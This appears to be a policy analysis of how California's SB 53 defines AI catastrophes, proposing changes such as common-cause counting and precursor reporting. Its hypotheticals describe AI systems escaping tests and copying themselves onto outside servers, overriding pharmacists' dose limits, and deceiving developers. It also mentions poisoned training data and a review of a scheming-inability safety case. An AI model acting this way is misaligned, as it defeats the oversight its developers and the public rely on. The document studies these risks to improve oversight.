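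Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a story set in 2040. By then fabricated videos have ruined public debate, criminals routinely break into household devices, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets collapse, people who no longer trust any source of news can't agree on what to do, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

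SB 53 could cover part of this story, since the cyberattack is a single incident and would easily exceed the law's thresholds. But a developer assessing that risk in advance would probably expect society to recover after a terrible few weeks. In the story, society can't recover because of earlier damage that isn't part of the incident.

Kasirzadeh considers two objections. The first is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, as Covid-19 showed. This only partly answers the objection, because the harm from Covid-19 spread quickly but the world recovered. The second objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She replies that the complexity is realistic and a reason to start monitoring for early warning signs. That seems right as a research programme, but a legislator also needs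 to know what level of harm should trigger a duty, which Kasirzadeh leaves to later work.

There is better evidence for less extreme versions of the problem. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "standing conditions" for low-severity harms that continue across a large population with no clear beginning or end. Its main example is OpenAI's disclosure that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. The figure doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed, since many would have had the same symptoms without it. But even if ChatGPT had seriously harmed only one in a hundred of them, that would be 5,000 people, and a developer could argue that each case was a separate incident.

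The usual reply is that other laws suit gradual harms better. Governments deal with smoking and air pollution through taxes, product rules and emission limits rather than disaster law. Another example is California's public nuisance suit against OpenAI, described in *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026). This reply is fairly convincing for individual harms, but less so for Kasirzadeh's scenario, where a privacy regulator, a labour ministry and an election authority might each see a tolerable problem while nobody is responsible for the combination.

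### Control lost before anyone is hurt

In the decisive scenarios that Kasirzadeh describes, a system that acquires computing power gets better at acquiring more, and each round leaves people less able to stop it. If so, the best and perhaps only time to intervene is before there are any casualties. Suppose a model copied itself onto servers around the world and nobody could ever remove it. The state laws would not count this permanent loss of control as a catastrophe until somebody died or lost property.

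The laws already require large developers to assess the risk that such an escape would lead to a catastrophe, but they leave a gap in what developers must report afterwards. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that a clause such as the one on deceiving the developer determines whether an event that has not yet done harm is reportable.

Gomez and colleagues argue that officials should hear about an event before any harm occurs if three conditions hold: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody does, and no single party can see both the danger and the eventual harm. They compare this with smallpox, where World Health Organization rules require a country to report even a single case. The third condition fits AI particularly well. A developer may see that somebody has copied its model's weights, but the resulting harm would happen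 on other people's computers, possibly months later.

However, an AI system can be "out of control" in many trivial ways, and California's emergency office reasonably says that SB 53 shouldn't make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. This is a good reason to define loss of control carefully, but a much weaker reason to require an injury, because whether anyone gets hurt is partly luck. The attack on Hugging Face involved more than 17,000 automated actions, according to KQED. If one of them had disabled a hospital's computers and injured a patient, the agents would have been no further out of control than they were.

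### Fifty-one deaths and extinction

California's law puts human extinction in the same category as the smallest incident above its threshold for deaths, although extinction would kill about 160 million times as many people.

One alternative is to rank risks by expected harm, or severity multiplied by likelihood. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes this for the misuse of AI. For each scenario, analysts would estimate the harm that would happen without AI, then the additional harm that AI makes possible, and use measures such as benchmark scores to judge how far a given model adds to it. Compare two invented risks:

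- a 1 in 1,000 chance of 60 deaths, or 0.06 expected deaths
- a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of 8 billion deaths, or 8,000 expected deaths

The second is a thousand times less likely, but its expected harm is more than 100,000 times greater. However, nobody can reliably tell a 1 in 1,000,000 chance from a 1 in 1,000,000,000 chance, and if the true chance is the smaller one, the expected harm falls from 8,000 to 8.

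Defenders of a single threshold can point out that it also covers larger disasters, since anything that could kill a million people could also kill 51. SB 53 also lets developers add higher tiers of their own, but developers don't always define levels of harm themselves. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of Google DeepMind's argument that a model was incapable of covertly pursuing its own goals. The company had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers did. They looked at New York's 50-person threshold and a graded scale from Britain's National Protective Security Authority, and settled on more than 100 deaths, thousands of casualties or more than $1 billion of economic impact. Their figure for deaths matches the British scale.

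### Many models, many users

Some harms involve so many actors that no single model's contribution is clear. Gomez and colleagues describe a network of more than 280 websites, linked to Russian military intelligence, that planted disinformation where AI developers would collect it as training data. An audit found that ten major chatbots repeated the network's stories 33% of the time.

Suppose one of those stories started riots that killed 60 people. Each of the ten developers could truthfully say that removing its model would have saved nobody, because people would have heard the story from the other nine chatbots. By that reasoning, no single developer caused the deaths, although the ten together may have. SB 53 would probably not apply anyway, because spreading a false story is not on its list of causes and the websites had already made the story public.

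Lawyers have dealt with similar problems before, for example when several factories pollute one river. SB 53's phrase "materially contribute" can also cover harm that would have been possible without the model, so a court could sometimes resolve the difficulty. Finding the pattern may be harder. Gomez and colleagues write that intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors uncovered the Russian operation, and that developers could not have detected it even by sharing all their data with one another.

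### The case for leaving the definition alone

A fixed number makes a law's coverage predictable. A company's lawyers can tell an engineer that the law covers incidents with more than 50 casualties, and the engineer can work with that. Gomez and colleagues, who want substantial changes to SB 53, agree that its numbers give clear trigger points. They contrast these numbers with the EU's test for breaches of fundamental rights. Before a developer could apply that test, somebody would have to list all the relevant legal obligations, decide what would breach each one, and work out which signs of a breach would appear in the developer's data.

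Several of the criticisms also treat the definition as a measure of harm, but its purpose is to establish what duties companies have. A speed limit similarly sets a duty without measuring how bad a crash would be, and it does not need to differ between a bus carrying 50 people and one carrying 60. A rough threshold may be good enough for a law that mostly requires companies to document and publish information. A low threshold is also cautious, because it covers extreme disasters without anyone having to estimate how extreme they are.

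On this view, gradual harms belong in consumer, employment, privacy and product-safety law, where officials already know the subject. Adding them to a catastrophe law could make it so broad that companies write long reports in which the few risks that could kill thousands of people are hard to find. Three states now use nearly the same definition, so a developer can do one assessment for all of them, but not if California alone changed its definition.

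The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, by Ziosi and colleagues, says that acting too early can entrench bad policies and acting too late can leave people unprotected. SB 53 has been in operation for less than a year, so lawmakers could reasonably wait for evidence before rewriting it. That is a better argument for keeping the 50-person threshold than for keeping the present limits on reporting, because the reporting rules determine how much of that evidence reaches the state. The same report says California will have to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

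### Five changes and what they would cost

Each change below copies something that insurers, disaster agencies or other regulators already do, but none would help with all four problems.

| Change | Gradual harm | Early loss of control | One threshold for all disasters | Many contributors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count by common cause | Partly | No | No | Only if they share one faulty model |
| Grade severity | No | No | Yes | No |
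| Track chronic risks separately | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Test capacity to cope | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Report precursors | No | Yes | No | No |

PCS counts cyber catastrophes by common cause, and EU law does the same for computer failures at banks and other financial firms. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), as reproduced in Advisera's *Article 8*, failures too small to be "major" can count as one major incident if they happen at least twice within six months and have the same apparent root cause. A similar EU rule for other digital services, reproduced in Advisera's *Article 4*, also requires the incidents to be serious enough when taken together.

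The word "apparent" is useful because a firm doesn't have to finish an investigation before it reports. Companies would still lose some certainty, since people could dispute whether two failures had the same cause. They would also have to keep records of small incidents and look for links between them. The European Union had to design its reporting form to allow for recurring incidents. California could instead restore the phrase "scheme, or course of conduct" from the draft described in MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. That wording fits fraud well but is awkward for a technical fault that nobody intended.

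**Grading severity.** A legislature could grade harms by severity, as the UK risk register does, and attach heavier duties to worse outcomes. For example, a developer might have to publish a plan for any risk that could kill more than 50 people, hire an outside reviewer above 1,000 deaths, and get a second opinion from the government above a million. This would direct effort towards the worst risks, but it would replace one boundary with three, and companies would have a reason to estimate 900 deaths instead of 1,100. The extra work would fall mainly on developers whose models could do the most damage, which seems fair.

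Grades can also miss harm that is spread across several categories. Gomez and colleagues tested their criteria on ten incidents. In one, users of the chatbot Grok made about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at the peak. They report that this case scored 3 out of 5 in several categories but did not reach 4 in any, although elsewhere they describe the total harm as level 4 or 5. The inconsistency suggests that their scale needs a rule for adding categories together, as the Swiss government's analysts do in francs.

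The UK's Chronic Risks Analysis is the obvious model for a separate track for chronic AI risks, but it has no triggers. Gomez and colleagues propose adding triggers like those banks use to monitor fraud. A bank expects a certain amount of fraud every month and raises the alarm only when losses exceed a set tolerance. AI developers would agree on categories of harm, measure them continuously and report unusual increases. If the baseline were 500,000 ChatGPT users with signs of a mental health crisis and the tolerance were 20%, OpenAI would have to report when the number passed 600,000.

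A rule based on increases in harm would be expensive because developers would have to monitor private conversations permanently. Their figures also aren't yet comparable. Anthropic, for example, found severe "disempowerment potential" in fewer than 1 in 1,000 Claude conversations, but that is not the same as a risk factor for psychosis. The rule also would not cover harm that already existed when measurement began, so a steady figure of 500,000 would never trigger a report. Kasirzadeh would go further and have a network of regulators share data on how harms in different sectors interact, alongside central oversight of the most advanced AI. This proposal comes closest to addressing accumulative risk, but it would probably need the most new staff.

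**A test of capacity to cope** would create the most uncertainty if developers had to apply it in advance, so it makes more sense for the officials who receive incident reports. They could prioritize incidents that local responders can't handle, especially soon after another emergency. In that respect the test fits Kasirzadeh's argument, which is largely about societies losing their ability to recover.

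The test could also apply to the developer, so that an incident would qualify if the company needed outside help to stop its own model. This version is much easier to judge. The attack on Hugging Face would probably have qualified, because KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack with its own testing.

**Reporting precursors.** Aviation authorities investigate near misses as well as crashes, and their investigations are not meant to assign blame. For AI, Gomez and colleagues list three events that should be escalated immediately even if nobody is hurt: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, and loss of the developer's control. OpenAI has said that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

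A short list of this kind could give companies more certainty, because a developer can usually show that somebody copied its weights more easily than it can show that the theft led to an injury. The state's workload would depend on how the list is worded. If five developers each had 80 incidents a year, about the number of losses of control that OpenAI disclosed to California's investigators, the state would receive 400 reports a year, or about eight a week. If every blocked attempt to leave a test environment counted, there could be far more. Mandatory reports might also discourage companies from looking for problems, which is one reason for aviation's no-blame principle.

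### One new clause, applied to two cases

SB 53 counts harm "arising from a single incident". California could replace those words with "arising from a single incident, or from incidents within 12 months that share an apparent root cause in a frontier model" and leave the rest of the definition unchanged.

In the first case, hospitals use a frontier model to control drug pumps. A flaw makes the model override pharmacists' dose limits, and it kills one patient in each of 60 hospitals, five a month for a year. Under the present wording, these are probably 60 separate incidents with one death each, so there is no catastrophe. The new clause would count the deaths together because they share a cause, which brings the total above 50. The model has also evaded its user's control, which is on the law's list of causes, so the deaths would qualify as a catastrophe.

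The clause would be slow to apply, though, because the 51st patient would not die until the eleventh month. If the drafters had used the EU's figure of six months as the counting period, the total would never have passed 30. The developer could also dispute the cause. If it released a partial fix halfway through the year and a slightly different fault killed the remaining 30 patients, its lawyers could argue that there were two causes with 30 deaths each.

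The clause would add very little to reporting, because one death from a loss of control already requires a report. Its main effect would be to make large developers plan before anyone died. A large developer that could foresee such a flaw would have to treat it as a catastrophic risk and explain in its published framework how it would manage it, for instance by checking every hospital after the first death.

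If the model miscalculated the doses without overriding anyone's limits, the new clause would make no difference, because the list of causes would still exclude unintentional errors. Legislators would have to add those errors to the list as well, or leave such accidents to medical device law.

In the second case, a model escapes from a test and copies itself onto rented servers. The developer needs nine days to find and delete every copy, but nobody is hurt and no property is lost. Counting incidents together by common cause wouldn't capture this case, because there are no casualties or property losses to add up. A definition would capture it if it required developers to report any loss of control that reaches computers outside the company or that they can't end within 24 hours.

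| | 60 deaths, dose limits overridden | 60 deaths, doses miscalculated | Loss of control, no casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe under the present wording? | Probably not | No | No |
| Catastrophe under the common-cause clause? | Yes | No | No |
| Report required now? | Yes, for each death | Apparently not | Only if the model deceived its developer in a way that shows a much greater risk |
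| Report required under the precursor rule? | Yes | Apparently not | Yes |

The precursor rule would need only a small amendment. SB 53 already lists "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury", and legislators could replace the last five words with the two new conditions. They would then have to define "loss of control" carefully, because the law would no longer use injury to separate a serious escape from a trivial one.
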